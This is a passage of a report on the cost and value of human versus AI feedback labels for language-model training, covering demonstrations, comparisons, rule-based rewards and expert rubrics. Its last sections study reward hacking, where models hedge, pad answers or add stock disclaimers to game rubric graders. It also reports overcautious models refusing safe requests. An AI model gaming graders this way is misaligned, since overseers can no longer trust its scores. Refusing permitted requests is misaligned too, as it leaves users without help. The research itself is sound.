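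Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 1,024 accurate labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out the 8B version's. This suggests that a laboratory with a very capable model should favour a small number of accurate labels, at least for knowledge already in the model. Vendors' labellers might behave differently from the small model in these experiments, because people make more varied mistakes.

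A buyer can also split its budget between kinds of question. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a simple setting in which collecting both comparisons and ratings of single answers gives more accurate scores than spending the same budget on only one of them.

### How few demonstrations are enough

The best-known argument for a small, carefully chosen dataset comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons. They used no vendor, taking 750 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, writing 200 themselves and choosing 50 from an existing collection. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a similar helpful style.

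Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those from the versions of other assistants available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google Bard and 65 per cent against OpenAI's DaVinci003. These assistants also differed from LIMA in their pretraining, so the results don't isolate the effect of the 1,000 demonstrations.

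The comparison with Alpaca is a closer test, because both models started from the same LLaMA. The researchers trained their version of Alpaca on 52,000 demonstrations and LIMA on 1,000, and the crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA. But a language model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the result shows that 1,000 good demonstrations can beat 52,000 weaker ones. It does not show that another 51,000 good ones would not have helped.

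Zhou and colleagues tested variety and answer quality separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 2,000 examples in each training set. GPT-3.5 graded the models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. The model trained on Stack Exchange also did better than one trained on wikiHow, whose answers are good but whose prompts nearly all ask how to do something. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. They also report that adding examples without adding variety brought sharply diminishing returns.

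"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains the model's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with a user. This would explain why adding 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's longer conversations. The small training set did less well on safety. It contained 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

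Meta reached a similar conclusion with vendor data for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets, used several thousand better ones from their own vendors, and report that results improved notably. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, having decided that tens of thousands were enough. Their check of 180 examples gives a reason for stopping, since a model whose answers are already about as good as the labellers' can't learn much by copying more of theirs.

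Another buyer cannot simply copy the figure of 27,540 annotations, because the results depended so much on the vendor. The Llama 2 paper does not report whether the vendors differed in their prompts, their writing or their accuracy, and each would need a different remedy.

Both results are from 2023 and concern short conversations. A model that has to complete a long task in unfamiliar software may need to learn new skills as well as a style, and 1,000 examples might cover only a small part of those skills.

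### Whether more comparisons still help

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about fifty times as many as its demonstrations, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate as the last ones arrived. Touvron and colleagues took this as a sign that more labelling would have improved the models further. However, the answers, the prompts and the labellers' experience also changed from batch to batch, which could have contributed to the increase.

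Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a reason to expect gains that continue but shrink. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. A hundred times as many candidates therefore adds only 1.4 standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a developer can't use them to find an answer better than the best of those. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain cannot exceed:

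σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A separate limit depends on how far optimisation moves the model from its starting point. A developer with few comparisons should optimise less, because its reward model has more errors that optimisation can exploit.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated up to 8,192 answers, used a smaller model to pick the best, and checked the choice against the large model's score. The gain followed the predicted curve closely. A curve based on the plain logarithm of M fitted some of the results almost as well, but that curve also implies diminishing returns.

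The table divides up the rise along the predicted curve. The cost uses the $16.67 per comparison from the earlier example.

| Increase in comparisons | Share of the total gain from 600 to 300,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 41% | $90,000 |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 36% | $900,000 |
| 60,000 to 300,000 | 23% | $4 million |

When Aouad and colleagues made about a third of the labels wrong, the curve still fitted, though less closely. Together, the curve and the formula for random errors give a rough idea of why developers tolerate noisy labels. A 25 per cent error rate has the same effect as cutting 300,000 comparisons to 75,000, which would lose only about a fifth of the gain in the table.

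It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the number of comparisons alone, because the larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A buyer who collected 300,000 comparisons on the same two prompts should not expect the same improvement. The labels also came from a single model, whose preferences were more consistent than those of any group of labellers.

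An Alibaba team tested much larger volumes using votes on public forums. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, treating the one with more net votes as the better. The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

- On answers with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a reply that is off topic, models of every size kept improving.
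- On questions with a right answer, such as mathematics and coding, mainly the larger models improved.
- On tests of people's or AI judges' personal preferences, there was no clear improvement with more data.

According to the team, the last result occurred because some of these tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers, while its models became less sensitive to style as they trained on more data. A flat score could therefore mean that the reward model had stopped improving or that the test favoured a bias the model had lost.

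The source of the votes mattered even when the volume was the same. Models trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for pairs from Reddit and 69.0 for pairs from Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, almost as high as pairs from the whole site. Judgements about mathematics seem to have taught the model something about good answers in general, which complicates the case for varied prompts.

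Forum votes are free, and they can reduce the number of labels a buyer needs. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba started with WorldPM, a preference model trained on forum votes, and trained it further into reward models using 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 preference comparisons. Starting from WorldPM helped in each case, and tended to help most when there were few comparisons.

### When more data adds nothing or does harm

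Other recent results depend heavily on whether anyone had checked the added data. In an early version of their project, Liu and colleagues at Skywork added 12 million unchecked public comparisons, and the reward model did no better than the original. When they added comparisons that had passed their checks, performance kept improving. Trained on about 290,000 of these, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

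The same team tested what makes a human check worth paying for. It had the same people check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions and trained a reward model on each set.

| What the checkers had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
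| Also search, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Before the checks, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance, though the checkers may also have improved with practice. Under the full procedure, they had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they remained responsible for the final choice. This is evidence for spending money on the time and tools to check an answer before paying for more quick opinions. Whether this is also cheaper depends on how much longer each check takes.

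NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference results show that even carefully collected comparisons can interfere with each other in training. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of the dataset and tested it on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two harder tests of whether a model can pick the better answer.

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
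|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, science and code (mostly English) | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |

A reward model trained only on the science comparisons, an eighth of the data, did as well as one trained on the whole dataset. The model trained only on non-English data scored highest on RM-Bench, although the benchmark is in English, probably because it was less biased towards longer answers. The model trained on English data chose the correct answer 84.6 per cent of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on non-English data, the fall was only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

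The reward model trained on the English comparisons did worse than the other on RM-Bench, but better when NVIDIA used each to train Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and only to 69.8 with the other. This does not settle which data was better, because an AI judge marks Arena Hard and may itself favour longer answers. NVIDIA also used different training prompts with each reward model.

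A reward model trained only on NVIDIA's code comparisons scored poorly on JudgeBench's coding questions, at 54.8 per cent. NVIDIA had told its labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tests only correctness. The labellers may have followed their instructions exactly and still produced data that led to a low score.

Meta, by contrast, saw no harm from mixing its own comparisons with public ones for Llama 2, and kept the public data hoping it would make the reward models more robust. It found that including 10 per cent helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training data improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. The effect of mixing probably depends on how much the sources disagree about what makes an answer good, so a buyer should test each source separately before combining them.

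### Why the answer differs between products

A demonstration shows the model a whole answer, often hundreds of words long, in a style it can already produce. A few thousand may be enough to establish that style, after which more demonstrations from the same writers add little. A comparison records only a choice between two answers, so the reward model needs many of them to learn which differences matter. Labellers can also choose between answers that are better than any they could write, so comparisons remain useful after demonstrations have stopped helping. Training also requires fresh comparisons as the model changes, which further increases the number needed.

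The experiments supporting this explanation measured different things. LIMA counted how often people liked a chatbot's answers, while Meta measured how well a reward model predicted labellers' choices. The reward model might keep getting better at prediction without noticeably improving the chatbot. None of the experiments described here trained the same model on every combination of several levels of labelling care and several quantities of human labels.

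A buyer can partly make up for this with its own data. It can train separate reward models on a random quarter of its comparisons, a random half and the full set, so that each has the same mix of old and new batches. If accuracy is still rising between half and all, another batch of the same kind will probably help. If accuracy has levelled off, the money may be better spent on different prompts or more careful labels.

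The test set has to be better than the training data for this to work. If a random 25 per cent of its labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model will score only 75 per cent. If the same labellers produced both sets and prefer long answers, the score will rise as the reward model learns that preference. A buyer with little money for experts should therefore spend it first on the thousand or so comparisons in the test set.

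## Which labels AI feedback replaces

Developers have trained language models on other models' judgements, known as AI feedback, since at least 2022. A model can compare two answers for a few cents, so a buyer needs a reason to pay people for every comparison. AI feedback works best when people can write down what they want and still test the results themselves.

### From a rule to a training label

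The research team starts with the instructions it would otherwise give to labellers, such as the earlier rule against unrequested advice in replies to customers. The team puts the rule into a prompt, followed by the customer's question, the two replies and a request to answer "1" or "2". It then records the probability the model gives to each number.

Models often favour an answer because of its position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports that when two answers swapped places, Google's largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position in 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent. The usual remedy is to ask the model twice, once in each order, and average the probabilities. If the model gives the shorter reply a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.60 in the other, the label is 0.70. A reward model that fits this label exactly will score the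 shorter reply ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher, whereas a person's single choice would push its prediction towards certainty.

People check a sample of the AI's labels. If they disagree with too many, the team rewrites the prompt and has the AI relabel the whole set. The team then trains a reward model on the finished labels, as in RLHF.

The developer can also skip the reward model and have a language model grade each new answer during training. Because the grades are for the current model's answers, this avoids relying on comparisons of an older model's answers, the problem that led Meta to collect new comparisons every week. In Google's test, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way 60 per cent of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same small model's labels.

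### Anthropic's written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used AI feedback to replace only the labels for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, then criticised and rewrote each answer according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

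The fine-tuned model next wrote pairs of answers, and another model used a principle to pick the less harmful answer in each pair. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

Those testers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But Anthropic had changed its instructions between collecting those labels and running the test. Its earlier labellers had judged only harm, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The testers had to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if the two were equally harmless. The human labels therefore reflected a standard that Anthropic had since abandoned, while the AI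 labels were based on newly written principles. The comparison shows the advantage of being able to update labels cheaply, but not that the model was a better judge than people following the same instructions.

Too much training on AI labels made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. Asking the labelling model to reason before choosing made its probabilities too extreme, so they limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent.

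### Google's comparison of quality and cost

Lee and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison. They trained one set of models on human labels and another on AI labels for the same tasks, and people then judged the results.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
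| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Adjusting for length lowered the figures for summaries to 61 and 59 per cent, but the two methods remained about equally good. The harmlessness result is less general because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, which had loose instructions and evasive answers.

Google's AI labeller agreed with people on 78 per cent of summary comparisons, but Google tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. It might have done noticeably worse on close pairs. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people in OpenAI's summarisation project, which was not restricted to such pairs.

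Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's 2023 prices, with each pair read twice, and the human figure on the price of Google's own labelling service. They left out the cost of training labellers and setting up the AI system, as well as the higher price of experts. At $16.67 per comparison, as in the earlier example, the difference would be far larger.

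For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted people's choices 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the one trained on human labels, but the final models were equally good. Rejecting the AI labels because of the reward model's lower accuracy would therefore have been a mistake. Combining AI and human labels brought no measurable gain over human labels alone.

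### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI had a different reason to try AI feedback. Its labellers' preferences were causing problems that more labels would not solve. In one experiment, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Vague instructions could also make a model overcautious or judgemental, and correcting the model meant relabelling old data or buying new data.

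Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The training reward is then:

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ (weight × probability)

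Suppose a request calls for a refusal, and the weights are 2 for refusing and -1.5 for judgemental language. A polite answer with a 0.95 probability of being a refusal and a 0.05 probability of being judgemental gains about 1.8 points. A judgemental refusal with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 gains about 0.6. In practice, software sets the weights using model-written answers whose correct order follows from the rules. This takes a few minutes on a laptop.

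The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to test and improve the grading prompts. They compared the method with a larger set of human safety labels from people who had worked under similar instructions for months.

| Training data or reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
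| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score weights the two percentages equally. On this measure, even the model without safety training beats the one with human safety labels. A developer that considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human labels. The unsafe-content result is also less certain than it looks, because only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for a firm refusal.

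Mu and colleagues had to correct the human-labelled data before this comparison. They had asked labellers to collect varied answers but had not said how many answers to safe requests should be refusals, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety comparisons made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's data. An audit of individual labels might have found no errors, because the fault lay in which answers people had collected. The researchers fixed it by adding bad refusals to the comparisons for safe requests.

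Rule-based rewards also give a buyer another way to handle labels made under old instructions. When Mu and colleagues added them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the resulting language model was safer and refused fewer innocent requests. The developer still has to repeat the reinforcement learning, and a new rule corrects old labels only on the points it covers. A rule against slang is easy to write, but Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to define a good essay with rules. They suggest combining rules with human preferences.

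### Giving human guidelines to a model

A developer may already have long instructions that worked well with people. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, put such instructions into GPT-4o's prompt and had it tag and categorise disease names in medical abstracts. They scored its strict agreement with expert tags from 0 to 1, and both missed and mistaken tags lowered the score.

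| Instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| Short task description | 0.36 |
| Human guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines revised by a model | 0.50 |
| Guidelines revised by a person with the model's error report | 0.58 |

The guidelines helped, but the best score remained well below the researchers' target of 0.8, which was based on the lowest agreement between the original human annotators. Those annotators had learned part of the standard during training by comparing their tags with the accepted ones, while GPT-4o had only the written guidelines. For example, GPT-4o often failed to tag "tumor", which the project counted as a disease because its medical dictionary did. A buyer who reuses guidelines written for people therefore also needs the decisions made in the labellers' chat room and review meetings.

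More detailed prompts don't always help. In Google's experiment, detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries from 76.1 to 77.4 per cent and made almost no difference for helpfulness. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt reduced agreement to 69.8 per cent. Most people have similar ideas of a good summary, and the model had probably learned them already. Guidelines are more useful when the standard includes arbitrary conventions, as in disease tagging.

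### Choosing which items go to people

If a model can handle the easy comparisons, people can concentrate on the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to find them without knowing the correct labels:

1. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the result.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
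3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom, because the reward model strongly contradicts them.
4. People label pairs just above these, where mistakes are also common.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on the corrected and most reliable labels, then repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues report that having people label only the hard pairs, and AI the rest, matched the quality of full human labelling on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's assistant conversations with 6 to 7 per cent of the human work. For 100,000 comparisons at $16.67 each, labelling 7 per cent by hand would cut the cost of human labelling from about $1.67 million to $117,000. The saving would be smaller if hard pairs took longer to label; at $50 each, 7,000 of them would cost $350,000.

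The ranking can miss mistakes that the language model makes consistently. If the language model always prefers confident medical answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and the ranking will place the bad labels among the most trusted. People check some of the most trusted labels, but they see less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. A mistake affecting 1 per cent of the trusted labels would probably appear in that check at most once or twice.

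For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used models to label the training data and people to verify a separate reference set. When the reward model got a reference pair wrong, software found up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for the labelling models to label next. When it got a pair right with 90 per cent confidence, the software found only one. The labelling models also received similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

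The team used the reference set to help choose both the training data and the best version of the reward model, so the set no longer provided an independent test. They kept another human-labelled set for occasional checks. A buyer who copies this design should also keep a separate human-labelled set, and should keep the final test items out of the labelling prompts.

Other studies disagree about which pairs are most useful for training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a weak model on a small set of human labels and gives more weight to the labels that model is confident about. It reports better results than using human labels for every pair. Part of the gain may come from favouring clear pairs, since Gao and colleagues also found that removing close pairs could help when they contained most of the errors. But in *Alignment Data Map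 for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) matched the results of a full dataset by training on the third of pairs whose answers were both good and similar in quality. A buyer therefore has to test a selection rule on its own task before ordering fewer labels.

Models can also help find mistakes in human labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four language models to re-examine datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then judged the disagreements without seeing either label. They found errors in 6 to 21 per cent of the original labels.

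When the models and labellers disagreed, the experts sided with the models in only 28 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, but in more than two-thirds when the models were over 95 per cent confident. A buyer can use the models to decide which labels an expert should recheck, but shouldn't let them replace labels automatically. The true rate of label errors may be higher than estimated, because Nahum and colleagues assumed a label was correct whenever the models agreed with it.

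### Preferences from ordinary users

A chatbot's users can also supply comparisons in place of contracted labellers. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to choose. Cai and Li point out that users know their own questions and may know more about the subject than a hired labeller. These choices also cost almost nothing to collect.

Users often know what they meant to ask but not whether the answer is true, so their choices are better evidence about tone or relevance than about medical facts. Users may also click carelessly.

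Cai and Li's method finds careful users by comparing a stronger model with a weaker one, but it still needs some trusted labels. They suggest that engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate how often careful people prefer the stronger model. With 50 pairs and a preference rate of about 65 per cent, the true rate could be between about 52 and 78 per cent, which is too wide a range to separate careful users from careless ones. Several hundred expert labels would make the estimate much more useful.

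### What buyers order instead

These methods reduce the need for routine comparisons and increase the need for people who can settle difficult ones. Because contracts are secret, outsiders can't measure how far orders have changed. In an invented example, a buyer with the earlier budget of $500,000 could replace its 30,000 human comparisons with this order:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100,000 AI labels at $0.06 | $6,000 |
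| 7,000 hard pairs at $40 | $280,000 |
| 1,500 reference pairs, each judged by three experts at $30 | $135,000 |
| Human check of 2,000 random AI labels at $16.67 | $33,000 |
| Writing and revising the rules | $46,000 |

The buyer now pays for 13,500 human judgements, fewer than half as many as before, but most cost about twice as much or more. The vendor needs fewer labellers, but they need more specialised knowledge. Their agreement rate will probably fall because they no longer see the easy pairs, so a contract that keeps the old agreement target would penalise the vendor unfairly.

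The random check finds mistakes that the selection method misses. Both this check and the reference set require labellers who judge blind and don't secretly use AI.

### When the labeller and the judge make the same mistake

The main objection to AI feedback is that the model in training can inherit the labelling model's biases. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify these biases, and recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. The danger increases if another language model evaluates the trained model. If the labelling model and the evaluator both prefer long answers, for example, the trained model becomes more long-winded and its score goes up. Combining several models' votes helps only if the models make different mistakes.

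Defenders of AI feedback can reply that people have biases too, as the suicide-hotline example shows. A developer can also test an AI labeller on thousands of pairs with the order of the answers reversed, which would be expensive with people. This test can detect position bias because the correct choice doesn't depend on the order, but no similar test can show whether a model's medical judgement is true.

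Bai and colleagues argue that written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, but they warn that automation can obscure how decisions are made. A general instruction to choose the less harmful answer still leaves the definition of harm to the model. Mu and colleagues leave less to the model by using narrow rules, but people have to choose those rules and check whether the grader applies them correctly.

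The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI experiments all used people to judge the final models, so they support replacing many of the labels used in training but don't show that a developer can do without human evaluation. The buyer in the example could instead spend its $135,000 for reference pairs on AI labels for another 2.25 million pairs, but it would be much less likely to discover that the labels were wrong.

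## Expert rubrics and reinforcement-learning tasks

An expert who writes a task with a grader has to decide what will earn a reward in answers that no model has written yet, while a labeller who compares two answers only has to decide which is better. A lawyer can prefer one letter to another without being able to say why, but a lawyer who writes a rubric has to explain what makes a letter good, clearly enough for a language model to check it. A wrong criterion also does more damage than a wrong comparison, because it affects the score of every attempt at the task, possibly hundreds, rather than one pair of answers.

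Demand for such tasks grew quickly in the year to early 2026. A product manager at Scale said that more than half of the firm's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures are one vendor's rough estimates.

Some tasks need a lot of preparation before anyone writes a rubric. Dzieza describes Mercor projects in which lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company. One team produced a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts for a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team used this material to write requests that a model would fail to carry out, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

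### A rubric, a loophole and a repair

In an invented example, a property lawyer writes a task about a 40-page lease. The tenant, a dental practice, asks, "How do we end this lease on 30 June 2027?" Under the lease, written notice must arrive by post at the landlord's registered office by 31 December 2026, and the practice must have paid all the rent due. In the rubric, the lawyer assigns 4 points for mentioning the deadline, 3 for post to the registered office and 3 for the rent.

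A short answer tells the practice to post the notice to the registered office so that it arrives by 31 December. It leaves out the rent and earns 7 points out of 10. A hedged answer says that the deadline could be 31 December or 31 March, that the practice can send the notice by email or by post to the registered office, and that it must have paid the rent. This answer mentions everything on the list, so it earns all 10 points and training would make the model hedge more, even though a tenant who followed the answer could lose the right to leave.

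The lawyer can close this loophole by rewarding only an unambiguous statement and by adding a penalty:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 31 December 2026 as the only deadline | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives post to the registered office as the only method | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says the practice must have paid all rent due | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a wrong deadline or a method the lease excludes | -5 | 0 | -5 |
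| Score, as a share of the 10 positive points | | 0.7 | -0.2 |

The new rubric also has weaknesses. An empty answer scores 0, more than the hedged answer. That is reasonable for a legal deadline, but if a rubric has many large penalties, the model may learn to say very little. A model could also earn full marks by copying out three pages of the lease and leaving the tenant to find the date. To catch such problems before delivery, the vendor can have a strong model write answers that score as highly as possible, then have another lawyer read the best-scoring ones without seeing the rubric.

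### How physicians wrote and checked HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example of the use of expert rubrics. It tests models on medical conversations, but developers can use similar rubrics for training. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations, some generated by software and others by people trying to expose a model's weaknesses. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or almost ten per conversation.

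Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, says that a judge model decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points divided by the maximum, as in the lease example. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern completeness and 33 per cent accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

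To check the grading, physicians judged whether answers met 34 criteria chosen because physicians strongly agreed on their importance. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians would agree by chance in about 65 per cent of cases. By a rough calculation, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is a little under 0.4.

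As a grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. A buyer who wants a more accurate grader would first need more consistent human judgments to measure it against.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A vendor can therefore avoid some disputes by adding the missing facts to the prompt. However, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, most of which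 remained unexplained. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, describes a similar problem with plausible answers that leave something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital.

The 34 criteria are a tiny part of the whole set. The check tests only whether people apply a criterion the same way, not whether a rubric covers everything that matters in an answer.

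Physicians who answered the HealthBench questions without AI scored 13 per cent on average. With access to OpenAI's models from April 2025, they scored 48 per cent, about the same as the models alone. The physicians without AI may have scored lower because they wrote shorter answers than the rubrics reward. If so, a buyer who wants high scores on such rubrics may get more from having experts write criteria than from having them write demonstrations.

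### What training on rubrics achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this at Scale AI with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
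|---|---|
| Demonstrations written by experts | 20.4% |
| AI grade from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| AI grade based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good reference answer. For these medical questions, experts could therefore have written only the reference answers and let a model write the rubrics. This finding is more credible because it comes from a company that sells expert data and would benefit from the opposite result. Even so, Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still produced most rubrics.

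In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with model-written rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria. Training with these rubrics produced HealthBench scores up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on AI grades without a rubric. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose by a relative 7 per cent. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with a grader, because the questions have right answers.

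The HealthBench results are less secure because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing.

One of the published rubrics shows why an expert should read what a model has written. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, probably a mistake for emulsifiers. The rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a model that pointed out the error could score lower than one that accepted the word. Removing the penalties written by the model left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it takes human experience to predict which mistakes a model will make.

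### Higher scores for worse answers

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the job properly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Scale AI, separated two causes: a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out.

To measure the grader's mistakes, the researchers had three stronger models from different companies check its decisions on criteria that the model in training had only just begun to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three checkers rejected 39 per cent of these new credits in medicine early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

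The most common mistake, in 33 per cent of cases, was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In the lease rubric, for example, a grader might give all 3 points to an answer that mentions post but not the registered office. The lawyer could reduce this risk by splitting the criterion in two. In 21 per cent of cases, the grader accepted an answer that was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

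The second problem remained even with a stronger grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model with those from a medical model trained using that grader. Model judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges from the same three model families without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

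The rubrics may explain the difference. About 90 per cent of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 per cent to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes stock disclaimers as an easy way to satisfy safety criteria without considering safety.

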